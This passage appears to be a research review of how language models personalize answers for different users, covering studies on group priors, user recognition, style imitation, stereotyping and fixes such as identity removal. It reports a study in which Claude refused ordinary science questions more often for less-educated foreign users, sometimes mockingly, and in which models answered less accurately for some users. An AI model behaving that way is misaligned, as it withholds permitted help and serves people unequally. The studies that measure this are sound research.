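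Suppose that 80% of the older half of a group find a comment offensive but only 40% of the younger half do, so the true figure is 60%. If the younger half writes 90% of what the group posts online, and a model weights the two halves accordingly, it will estimate 44%, a representation error of 16 percentage points. If the two halves agreed, the same imbalance would cause no error. Amin and colleagues prove that, in general, the squared representation error can't exceed the disagreement within the group multiplied by a measure of how badly the model weights the group's parts. On this account, a group with little text online is at risk mainly when its members disagree and those who write are unlike the rest.

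In one example of processing error, a comment called all men trash, and Qwen3-32B had to estimate what percentage of non-binary people would find it toxic. The model answered 42%, reasoning that non-binary people weren't the target, but the actual figure was 89%. It had applied its own definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react.

Amin and colleagues studied smaller groups using DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by more than 100 people. Their main tests used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose error rose as the group became more specific. In further tests, all 16 models did worse as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. Error was also generally higher for less common groups, such as Black people compared with White people, although they tested only three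 models on this.

In an exception to this pattern, several models became more accurate when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those men with no more than a high-school education. Amin and colleagues suggest that young men may be well represented in the training data.

Some of the rise in error may come from having few raters in a group. Amin and colleagues treat each group's average rating as the truth, but a narrow group within a pool of 100 or so people may have only about ten members. If 30% of a group would call a reply unsafe, the average of 100 raters has an expected squared error of 0.002, and the average of ten has 0.021. A perfect model would therefore appear to do ten times worse on the smaller group. Small group size can't explain all of the rise, because it would have raised the error for young men as well.

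DICES is only one dataset, and it covers only safety judgements. Amin and colleagues also used 120 online comments with toxicity ratings from women, men and non-binary people. A single estimate from a GPT model was closer to each group's average rating than a single person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. The models' error was only slightly higher for non-binary people than for women or men.

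The models were worse at predicting which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. Estimates made by people from these groups correlated with the real differences at 0.312, compared with 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 0.071 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on. At low or moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 did about as well as people, but at high effort it scored only 0.075. A model can therefore come close to a small group's average by predicting what most people find toxic, yet miss how the group differs from others. An assistant needs to predict those differences to adapt to a user's group.

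### Wrong answers for some users

Sometimes information about a user makes a model worse at questions that have nothing to do with the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The test used 1,000 school science questions from the SciQ dataset and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA.

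In one experiment, they wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education but kept the hobbies the same and the wording very similar. These are the percentages of science questions each model answered correctly:

| User described | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more education | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more education | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
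| American, less education | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less education | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

The experiment measures a gain gap, because every user got the same questions and the answers without a biography serve as the generic baseline. Claude's gain was −0.8 points for the Iranian user with more education and −26.3 points for the one with less. On the misconception questions, Claude's score fell from 78.2% without a biography to 66.2% for the Iranian user with less education. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment, but in another its science score fell by two to three points for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China.

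All three models were also significantly less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography was in non-native English, as in "my English, not so perfect, yes?" Accuracy dropped most for a user with both poor English and little education.

Claude also refused to answer more often. Averaged over both sets of questions, it refused 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users and 3.6% of the time when given no user biography. The researchers judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, including some in imitation broken English. One question asked which bombs release much more of their energy as heat than conventional ones. Claude correctly answered "nuclear" when given no biography, but when the user was described as a Russian villager, it declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing.

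These results are evidence about particular biographies more than about groups of people. Each group had only one or a few biographies, a language model wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they are exaggerated. The wording alone can have a large effect. Llama 3 got 67.4% of the science questions right for the educated American in the table, but 89.1% and 90.2% for two other educated Americans in another experiment, whose biographies were modeled on those of real PhD students. The researchers tested many questions per biography, so they can be confident that a biography changed the answers, but not that a model would treat another person with the same background the same way.

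In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) added only "I am" and an identity to the system prompt. They used 31 identities, such as Hindu, teenager and physically disabled. They tested models released in 2023 and 2024 on general knowledge, maths and programming, and on whether the models refused harmful requests.

Stating any identity lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on general knowledge but raised GPT-4o's. GPT-3.5 tended to do worst for "African" among the racial identities, which would fit the hypothesis that personalization works worse for underrepresented people. But it also tended to do worst for "man" among the gender identities and "straight" among the sexual orientations, which a lack of training text is unlikely to explain.

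The effects on safety were also mixed. GPT-3.5 refused more harmful requests when the prompt stated any identity for the user. Across models, describing the user as a minor typically increased refusals, which parents may want, while describing the user as a non-binary person tended to reduce them.

Vijjini and colleagues measured how much scores vary across identities by taking the square root of the mean squared distance from the average score. For the larger open models, this came to between 1.63 and 4.76 points with general knowledge and safety combined. The measure does not show which identities score lower.

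They also traced the variation in general-knowledge scores through the stages of training. It grew most when developers trained the models to follow instructions, in one case from 1.54 to 2.21, and fell slightly when they then trained the models on human preferences. This suggests that post-training contributes to the problem, although the variation may have been low after pretraining only because the models did poorly for everyone.

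### A different failure from a wrong prior

A science question has the same answer for a professor and a fisherman, so the model doesn't need to know the user's preferences. It also has the knowledge it needs, since it answers correctly when told nothing about the user. Someone who gets a bad meal plan because the model inferred her needs incorrectly should benefit from telling it more, but a user who gets worse science answers because of a biography would do better to leave the biography out. Since the model already has the scientific knowledge, adding training text about Iranians with little schooling might not improve Claude's science scores.

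Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that human raters may be part of the cause. During post-training, raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, which could train a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated.

Some direct evidence suggests that the knowledge remains intact. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the misconception questions with 18 different user identities. Its accuracy varied by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. They then trained small classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the numbers inside the model as it processed each question. The best classifiers were right 86% to 87% of the time whatever the identity, so the model still held the information that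 separates true from false. These accuracies are averages over ten classifiers, which would smooth out some variation.

### Keeping the facts the same for everyone

If the model already has the right answer, developers can try to stop the user's identity from affecting it. The simplest way is to instruct the model. When Vijjini and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B that its reasoning and safety shouldn't depend on who the user was, the variation between identities fell from 3.53 to 1.84. But such instructions often lowered overall accuracy. Further preference training of Mistral 7B reduced the variation only from 3.60 to 3.27, or to 3.17 when the training examples included user identities.

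Zhang and colleagues instead remove the identity before the model answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Software finds statements about the user's identity, and a language model decides whether each one affects the information needed to answer.
2. The system deletes the irrelevant statements and answers the rewritten question.
3. If wanted, the model adjusts the tone for the user. A check then compares the two versions, and the user gets the neutral one if the content has changed.

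The researchers tested the first two steps on Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows how much the variation between identities changed, compared with the same models without any protection:

| What the test measured | With an instruction to ignore identity | With irrelevant identity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | −11% | −77% |
| General knowledge | −73% | −89% |
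| Complete answers to ambiguous questions | −10% | −73% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +32% | −57% |

The 89% figure is due in large part to gpt-oss-20B, whose scores differed from the average by 4.5 points before protection and 0.25 points after. For the other two models, the variation in general knowledge scores fell by 53% and 63%. Even without protection, scores for different identities were on average less than one point from the mean in ten of the 12 combinations of model and test.

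These three models date from 2024 and 2025, and the most capable assistants of 2026 may behave differently. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 still changed its advice in response to signals of the user's race, but they measured how much the advice changed, not whether it became less accurate.

Removing the user's identity is bound to reduce variation, because it makes the prompts nearly the same for everyone. Deciding what to remove is harder. The system can safely delete the fact that the woman in Gondar is Orthodox when she asks how to fix a puncture, but if she asks for a week of fasting meals, deleting it would put the eggs and yoghurt back in the plan. The four tests consist mostly of questions to which the user's identity is irrelevant, so a system can score well by deleting it, and the tests barely measure how often it would delete something the user needs.

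## Does it matter how visible a person is online?

The studies so far mostly compare groups of people, but models also learn facts about a few individuals by name. A person can be obscure while their groups are well documented, or the reverse. A bus driver in Ohio who has never posted anything online still belongs to several well-documented groups. An Ethiopian novelist may have a long English Wikipedia page, even though models have learned little about how her neighbours live.

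### How many people does a model know by name?

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured individual recognition with a score called NameRank. They gave 36 models a person's name, job, employer and field, and asked what else the models knew. The models had to answer from memory, without searching the web, and could reply "unknown". Another model compared each answer with a reference text. It counted an answer as recognition only if it contained at least one specific, correct fact that the model couldn't have guessed or taken from the question. The score is a simple share:

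NameRank = (number of models that recognize the person) / 36

| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Originators of named AI methods | 0.65 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 |
| People listed as authors of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Invented people | 0.02 or less |

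Only about one model in eight recognizes a typical Olympiad gold medallist. (Small differences in the table mean little. In the run that included the Nobel laureates, smaller samples of researchers and medallists scored 0.46 and 0.19.)

Li and Shi also tested all 103 medallists from China's 2009 national informatics olympiad. Of these, 28 of the 49 bronze medallists and 16 of the 34 silver medallists were not recognized by any model. Bojie Li, the paper's first author, was one of the best-known bronze medallists, with a score of 0.22.

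NameRank doesn't cover ordinary private people, but they would presumably score about as low as invented ones. An assistant also usually has less information about a person than the models in this test, since a chat may include only a first name. Whether a model recognizes a user can therefore explain differences in personalization for only a small number of users.

Asking a model how well it knows someone is a poor substitute for testing what it recalls. When Li and Shi asked models which of two names they knew better, the answers reflected how widely known each name was among all the models, but had almost no correlation with what the model answering had recalled.

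### Why some people are better known than others

An earlier study, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), analysed how well 140 models recognized 345 computer scientists. For full credit, a model had to name the person's research area and a real paper, system, employer or co-author. The average recognition rate was 7% for researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% for those with at least 10,000.

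Citations and the h-index together explained about 35% of the variance in recognition, only slightly more than citations alone. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.

Li attributes much of the rest to how often a person's name appears in other text, and how clearly that text refers to them. Researchers associated with a very popular software tool or a Wikipedia page had recognition rates of at least 86%, whatever their citation counts. After controlling for citations, the rate was 22.6% for people with common East Asian names and 44.6% for people with unique names, probably because models confuse people who share a name. Rates also differed by field, averaging 44% for programming-language researchers and 18% for computer architects, although the architects had more citations. Li suspects that tutorials, blogs and course materials explain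 the difference, but didn't measure how much of this text each field has.

The explanation relies partly on a close look at only 20 researchers, too few to show how much each factor matters. For at least two of them, the citation database had included work by someone else with the same name. Such errors make citations look less informative than they are, so they may account for some of the unexplained 65%.

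In the NameRank study, citations and the h-index together explained 28% of the variance among 603 researchers. The lower figure is unsurprising because the sample excluded people with fewer than 500 citations, and citations explain less of the variance when their range is narrower.

Being useful to many people doesn't guarantee recognition either. A website that tracked American visa appointments scored 0.39, despite a peak audience of nearly a million. Tianshou, an open-source software tool, scored 0.78, but its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. On average, models were no better at recognizing people when the question mentioned their creations.

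Recognition also differs by country. Computer science faculty in the United States averaged 0.64 and those in China 0.33, but the Chinese sample had only eight people. Li and Shi think American researchers benefit from the amount of English text surrounding their work. The language of the question seems to matter much less, because asking in Chinese changed each group's average by at most 0.04.

### Copying a private person's writing style

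An assistant doesn't need to recognize a user if she supplies samples of her writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested personalization directly by checking whether models could copy the styles of 400 everyday authors from such samples.

The researchers summarized a text the author had written, then asked a model to write a full version from the summary. Six models did this with five samples of the author's other writing, and four also did it without samples, which provides a generic baseline. A program trained on the authors' real texts then guessed who had written each new one. The table shows how often the right author was among its top five guesses, averaged over the four models:

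| Kind of writing | No samples (%) | Five samples (%) | Author's own text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 85.9 | 89.9 | 94.9 |
| Emails | 28.1 | 59.5 | 79.8 |
| Blogs | 18.0 | 40.4 | 95.5 |
| Online forums | 19.0 | 29.9 | 89.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. The news result may reflect topic more than style, because the program could usually identify journalists without any writing samples, probably because each covered particular topics and the summary revealed the topic. Samples added only 4 points for news, compared with 31 for emails, 22 for blogs and 11 for forums. Blog imitations improved a great deal with samples but still fell far short of the bloggers' own writing.

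The other three metrics gave a similarly mixed picture:

- A second program judged whether the new text and the original had the same author. It said yes for 96% of emails written with samples and 85% without, but for only 19% and 9% of blog posts.
- A comparison of word choice and syntax found that samples brought the text closer to the author's usual style, though not as close as the author's own writing.
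- GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, accepted over 99% of the real texts as human. It never accepted more than 55% of a model's texts for any kind of writing.

Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, all the texts were in English, and no people judged the results.

Newer models still do poorly at this task. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models on 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. Each model read three reviews by each person and wrote a new one about a different type of product. An imitation succeeded if a program that compares writing styles attributed it to the author of the real reviews. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, and the others, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, at most 2.5%. Gemini succeeded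 largely by copying. Its reviews repeated about 700 sentences exactly, while a comparison of the reviewers' own reviews found only 58 exact matches.

Even within this group, the most consistent reviewers were easier to imitate. Reviewers whose style differed more from other people's were not clearly easier or harder to imitate. This is only weak evidence against the idea that unusual people get worse personalization, because most models failed with almost everyone.

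Neither study included well-known authors, and a limited search found no study that compared well-known and private people under the same conditions. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) reports that people rated imitated answers as more authentic than the speakers' real debate answers, but these raters knew the speakers only as public figures. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), a case study of one person, five strangers chose some simulated replies more often than the real ones, while seven acquaintances preferred the real ones. Imitations of politicians may therefore seem good partly because the raters don't know the speakers personally.

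### When recognition misleads a model

A model that recognizes a name can also make wrong assumptions about someone else who shares it. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave these people the names of 995 public figures. Three models had to label each person's occupation, age and country using only the text. This is an annotation task, not personalization, but it separates the information in the text from what the model learned about the name in training.

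When the text contradicted what they had learned about the famous person, all three models followed the text. When the text left out a detail, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, age 14.9% and country 6.8%. It never did so for invented names. For example, it labelled someone called Sheryl Crow as an entertainer although the text mentioned only long walks and a vegetable garden. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in missing details this way.

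This resembles a prior that gives way to clear evidence but fills in missing information. A private user who shares a celebrity's name could get answers based on the celebrity's life until she corrects the assistant. For the celebrity herself, the guesses would usually be right, since 98.6% of Luna's unsupported labels were true of the famous person. But the models' memories can be wrong or out of date. When the models recognized a public figure, they named the same country of residence as the reference data only about 87% of the time.

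In a mock job screening with little information about the applicants, a famous name also raised an applicant's leadership rating from Gemini by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. The rating from GPT rose by 0.22 points, but that increase was not significant in the stricter confirmation test.

Two simple safeguards eliminated the use of remembered facts. One was a sentence warning that the person might share a name with someone famous, and the other was replacing the name with a placeholder. However, the warning also lowered GPT's accuracy in labelling gender from 85.9% to 77.7% on texts that stated the person's gender.

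### Low visibility protects privacy

A model can't reveal facts it never learned about someone. A person with little writing online is also harder to impersonate, because a fraudster has fewer samples to give a model. A user might reasonably accept somewhat less accurate guesses from an assistant in return for these protections.

Obscurity doesn't protect people completely. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested how well models detect personal names in text. For some types of name, the models missed rare names more often than common ones. Software that uses a language model to remove personal details could therefore fail to protect some people with unusual names.

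People's legal rights over facts a model has learned about them are also unclear. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) discusses a dispute over whether the model itself processes personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner has argued that it doesn't, partly because training turns names and facts into abstract numbers.

### Does recognition improve personalization?

A limited search found no study linking a person's recognition score to the quality of the personalization they receive, so this part of the hypothesis is untested.

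Wang and Song's use of matched names suggests a way to test whether visibility matters. An assistant could answer a well-known user's requests twice, with the same facts about her each time, once under her real name and once under an invented one. She would then judge both answers blind. Any difference would show what recognition adds to the facts she supplied. This would be a better test than comparing famous users with unknown ones, because famous people may also differ in language, education and how much others write about their profession.

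## What happens to people who differ from their group?

A model that doesn't recognize a user by name can still treat him as a typical member of his groups. For example, a vegetarian cattle rancher in Texas might get a meal plan full of beef.

People who differ from their group provide a clear test of how much a model relies on its prior, meaning its assumptions about the group. Researchers can give a model equally good evidence about two users' preferences and vary only whether those preferences fit the stereotype of the user's group. A model that relied only on the evidence would do equally well for both users, while one that relied only on the prior would do well for the typical user and worse than chance for the other. Comparisons between countries or languages are less clear because they change many things at once, including how well the model writes.

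### Hints in a long chat history

*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on personalization itself, though with invented users. GPT-5 expanded short descriptions into 1,000 detailed personas with more than 20,000 preferences in total, then turned each preference into a conversation that reveals it, usually indirectly. For example, a user asks for help polishing an email that mentions where they like to eat. A user's conversations form a history of up to 32,000 tokens, or 128,000 with unrelated coding and maths added. The model under test reads this history and chooses among four reasonable replies to a new request, only one of which suits the user.

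These are the average results for six OpenAI models, including GPT-5-Chat and o4-mini:

| Type of preference | Accuracy (%) | Points above chance (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 48.9 | 23.9 |
| Neutral | 41.6 | 16.6 |
| Anti-stereotypical | 33.0 | 8.0 |

Jiang and colleagues filtered out questions that a chatbot could answer without the history, so the last column is a rough measure of personalization gain. Users with anti-stereotypical preferences gained about a third as much as users with stereotypical ones. Removing the unrelated material from the histories didn't significantly improve accuracy, so their length doesn't seem to be the problem.

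Lucky guesses could explain the whole gap. Suppose a model picks up the hint equally often for every type of preference and guesses the rest of the time. If its guesses about neutral preferences are no better than chance, it must pick up about 22% of the hints to match the score for neutral preferences. To match the other two scores, its guesses would have to be right 34% of the time for stereotypical preferences and 14% for anti-stereotypical ones. Such a model would be more accurate for typical users only because its guesses favour their preferences.

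After writing a preference for a persona, GPT-5 inferred from the preference alone who was most likely to hold it. The researchers then labeled the preference by whether this inferred persona was close to the original or opposed to it. The labels therefore reflect GPT-5's associations, not what real people in each group prefer. They are suitable for testing whether OpenAI's models rely on their priors, but models with different associations might show a smaller gap.

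The labels could also be wrong about real groups. If GPT-5 associated Ethiopian food mainly with meat stews, it might label a preference for vegan dishes as anti-stereotypical for the woman in Gondar, although fasting makes such dishes ordinary there. GPT-5 also wrote the hints, and it may have written weaker ones for atypical preferences. That would violate the test's requirement that the evidence be equally good for every user. *APM* (2026), another test of personalization, avoids stereotypes by assigning style preferences to user attributes at random, so a model has to infer the preferences from the user's history.

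### When the prompt states the view outright

An earlier study avoids some of these problems, although it tests persona prompting, not personalization. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked seven models to write statements as someone with a particular demographic label and opinion. They called a persona incongruous if people with that label were less likely to hold that opinion in surveys of Americans. One example is a political liberal who supports higher military spending.

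GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the requested opinion or the opposite one. The models wrote statements supporting the requested opinion 9.7 percentage points less often for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. The table shows how often they succeeded, including when the prompt gave no label at all:

| Subject of the opinion | No label (%) | Label that fits (%) | Label that clashes (%) |
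|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

A label that fitted the opinion made almost no difference, but one that clashed sometimes led the model to argue for the opposite side. Each of the 60 opinions appeared with both kinds of label, so differences in difficulty between opinions can't explain the gap. The prompt also stated the opinion, so the models didn't have to infer it.

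All seven models are old, and the best of them, GPT-3.5, had trouble only with politics, where its success rate fell from 100% to 83.5%. Newer models may no longer have this problem on a task this simple. But the people it affects are common. Liu and colleagues calculate that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

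### Guessing who the user is

A model may associate a user with a group the user never mentions. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote chats in which a user asks for advice over six rounds and mentions foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypical of some group. They ran these chats through three small open models. To see which group each model associated with the user, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the user's group from the numbers inside the model.

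When users mentioned stereotypically Asian things but not their race, the probe for Gemma 2 classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral chats. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

Some of these assumptions persisted even when the user had stated a different identity at the start. When white or non-binary users later mentioned things stereotypical of another group, Gemma's probe picked that other group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated one in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe made this mistake less often, but it still picked the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

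The effect on the models' answers was smaller. When users asked directly about their race or gender, the models rarely named the stereotyped group. When users made indirect requests, such as for books about people like them, only Gemma consistently mentioned the wrong gender more often, in an extra 8% to 26% of answers.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by steering them, which meant adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the model's internal numbers. By the end of the chat, the models ranked the stated group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. Steering too hard made the models answer with only the group's name. The method mostly failed for users who hadn't stated an identity. Steering toward "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect requests.

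One ordinary chat seems to reveal little for a model to stereotype, though an assistant with memory can draw on many. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6 guess seven facts about real people from single chats. It did better than always guessing the largest group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. They also added requests for advice to the end of real chats and gave these to three other models. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360, while individual chats could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. The topic of the chat predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did.

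Models also invent details about individuals. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a user and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. On average, 31.1% of the models' claims about the user had no basis in the facts, and another 10.5% were stereotypes. Together, these made up 44.8% of claims about stereotypical personas but 37.0% of claims about counter-stereotypical ones, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting.

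This result doesn't necessarily contradict those from PersonaMem-v2, because the two studies measure different things. Sun and colleagues counted every claim that went beyond the three facts, whether or not the claim was true, so a model can make fewer unsupported guesses about an unusual person and still get more of them wrong.

Wrong guesses can persist once they are in an assistant's memory. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 noted early on that a user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the note after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The pilot had only two personas, and the models had instructions to keep earlier notes.

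### Pulled toward the middle of the group

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether demographic profiles make a model's answers less individual. Seven models answered 55 questions on behalf of each of 1,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey. The profiles listed facts such as age, education, occupation and continent. The study simulated survey responses and did not test personalization.

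The main measure, the homogenization rate, uses the median answers of each demographic group as the group's centre. It is the share of people for whom:

distance(model's answers, group's centre) < distance(person's own answers, group's centre)

If the model's answers were as varied as those of real group members, they would be closer to the group's centre than the person's own answers about half the time. With profiles, the rate was 80.8% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, the highest of the seven models. For five models, the rate was significantly higher than when the researchers shuffled people between groups at random, so these models were responding to each person's own group.

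The profiles also made five of the seven models more accurate, as measured by the correlation between the model's answers and the person's. GPT-5.1 improved only from 0.584 to 0.613, while Llama-3.1-70B improved from 0.336 to 0.605. The other two models got slightly worse. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, still had a homogenization rate of 69.4%, so its answers moved toward the group's without becoming more accurate.

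The homogenization rate is weak evidence for Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the models sacrifice individuality for accuracy, because we would expect a high rate from a good guesser who has only a profile. A model that always gave the group's median answers would score close to 100%, and those answers would be sensible for someone known only by a label. A low rate can simply mean noise. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.0%, but it was also the least accurate model when given profiles.

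The same caution applies to the study's more hopeful result. When the researchers replaced the profile with a dialogue, the average homogenization rate fell from 66.2% to 43.8%. But GPT-5 had written these dialogues from the profiles, so it had made up any individual detail in them. GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person. Its accuracy was 0.539 with dialogues about careers and 0.574 with dialogues about investment, both lower than with no information. In a check with 80 real conversations, three of four models also moved away from the centre, but the check did not measure accuracy.

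### Fewer options on the list

Profiles can also narrow the range of options a model offers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* measures this with 100 requests for advice and 50 personas. For each request, the researchers pooled the options models had suggested to any persona, and a language model marked which would be useful to each persona. Across 13 models, answers included an average of 81% of the useful options without a profile and 43% with one. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 87% to 34%.

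Which options disappear matters more than how many, since a shorter list can still be better. In answers to a question about extra income, personas aged 22 or under got more suggestions such as online surveys and small digital tasks. Women got more suggestions about selling crafts, and people in poor physical health were less likely to see better-paid work such as consulting. These patterns come from a single question with 42 possible answers, so some could be due to chance.

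The study doesn't compare typical personas with unusual ones, but this kind of narrowing would plausibly harm unusual people more. A chronically ill accountant who would make a good consultant loses the option that suits her best, and she may never notice it is missing. Telling the model to consider first whether it needed the user's information helped only a little. When the prompt included both a profile and memory, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options from 39% to 45%.

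### When does group information stop helping?

The argument for using group information is that it improves guesses on average when nothing else is known. Two studies support this. Zhong and colleagues found accuracy gains, and in the study of digital twins, 14 demographic facts helped nearly as much as answers to more than 500 questions. Ignoring groups also has a drawback. Among the speech models in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, those that stereotyped users less by gender also tended to adapt less when users asked them to.

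The stronger the other evidence, the sooner the defence fails. Suppose 80% of ranchers want beef in a meal plan. With no other information, the odds that a rancher wants beef are 4 to 1. If he asks for a lentil recipe, and people who don't want beef are three times as likely to make that request, the odds fall to 4 to 3, still in favour of beef. After a second, independent hint of the same strength, they are 4 to 9, and the model should drop the beef.

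If the model relies on an exaggerated stereotype and estimates that 95% of ranchers want beef, two hints aren't enough, and a rancher who doesn't want beef has to give a third. The same overconfidence slowed learning in the example about blunt comments.

Even an ideal reasoner would therefore serve unusual people worse while the evidence is ambiguous, and this may explain some of the gap in PersonaMem-v2. But ambiguity is no excuse once the user has stated the preference. If the rancher says he is vegetarian, his occupation should no longer affect whether the plan includes beef, though it may still help determine how large his breakfast should be. The models that Liu and colleagues tested failed in this simpler situation. The prompt stated the opinion, but a conflicting label still shifted their responses away from it.

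## Can more training data or user feedback close the gap?

Developers could correct a model's wrong assumptions about a user by giving it better information about her group or by letting it learn from her own reactions. In the formula for combining a prior with evidence, better group data moves the prior mean closer to what members of the group want. Individual feedback reduces the weight of the prior, whatever its mean.

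### Personas built from survey answers

When a prompt identifies someone only as being from Ghana, the model relies on whatever it has learned about Ghana. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) replaced such country labels with the values of real people. The study tested survey simulation, not personalization.

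They used ten World Values Survey questions that political scientists combine into a cultural map of the world. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The method has three steps:

1. For every possible answer to each question, a language model writes one sentence beginning with "You" that describes a person who gave it.
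2. The researchers draw real respondents from a country's survey and join the sentences that match each person's answers into a persona.
3. The model under test answers new questions as each persona, and the researchers average the results to estimate the country's answers.

The wording of persona sentences matters because models infer too much from them. Personas worked better when the instructions for writing them discouraged wording that implied broader views. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality shouldn't suggest that the person is conservative about everything else.

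Abels and colleagues tested 12 models on 35 other survey questions in ten places. Nine, including Ghana, Jordan, Moldova and Japan, are at the edges of the cultural map. The tenth is the United Kingdom, where simpler prompts already did fairly well. Value personas reduced the error for most combinations of model and country, and they helped most in countries that training data covers thinly, such as Ghana. This substantially narrowed the gap between countries, although the paper shows the size of the improvements only in charts. Value personas also beat personas made from demographic facts, and adding a person's nationality made only a modest difference.

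We would expect this if the models' main problem is a wrong prior, because a model with poor assumptions about Ghana can still make good use of evidence about Ghanaians. But the method supplies the missing information in the prompt each time and leaves those assumptions uncorrected, so it needs a survey of the people concerned.

Good national averages also don't imply good predictions for individuals, as Abels and colleagues point out. Even with value personas, the models' answers varied much less than people's. Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely, would add variety but also pull the average toward the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore adjusted each probability as follows:

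adjusted probability ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(βr)

Here p is the model's original probability for an answer, r is the answer's number on the scale, T is the temperature, and β is chosen to keep the average unchanged. The adjusted answers were about as varied as people's, but the formula only spreads the answers out and adds no information about which Ghanaians disagree with the majority.

### Invented preferences for readers in four countries

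Fine-tuning on preferences normally requires people to compare many pairs of answers. In *GRAVITY*, Dey, Rosa and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this work by using made-up comparisons. They tested personalization directly, using book descriptions tailored to a reader.

The researchers chose 400 Amazon reviewers, 100 each from the United States, Brazil, Japan and India. GPT-4o read each person's reviews and inferred whether they would support each of 150 statements about values. Other software estimated their personality, and their reviews showed which genres they liked. From each profile, the researchers created about 1,000 pairs of options and marked one of each pair as the user's choice. In one pair, Maria meets friends for a walk after work, and John skips outings to finish more projects. If GPT-4o had inferred that a user values leisure, Maria's scenario counted as that user's choice.

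Dey and colleagues trained a single Llama 3.1 8B model on all these pairs and gave it the reader's profile when it wrote a description. GPT-4o then played the part of each reader and compared the new descriptions with the originals:

| How the model wrote the new description | Preferred to the original (%) |
|---|---|
| Told to be more engaging, with no user information | 63.5 |
| Given the reader's demographics | 68.5 |
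| Given the reader's most relevant reviews | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on preferences invented from demographics | 79.0 |
| *GRAVITY* | 82.5 |

The first row is a generic baseline, so personalization with *GRAVITY* added 19 points.

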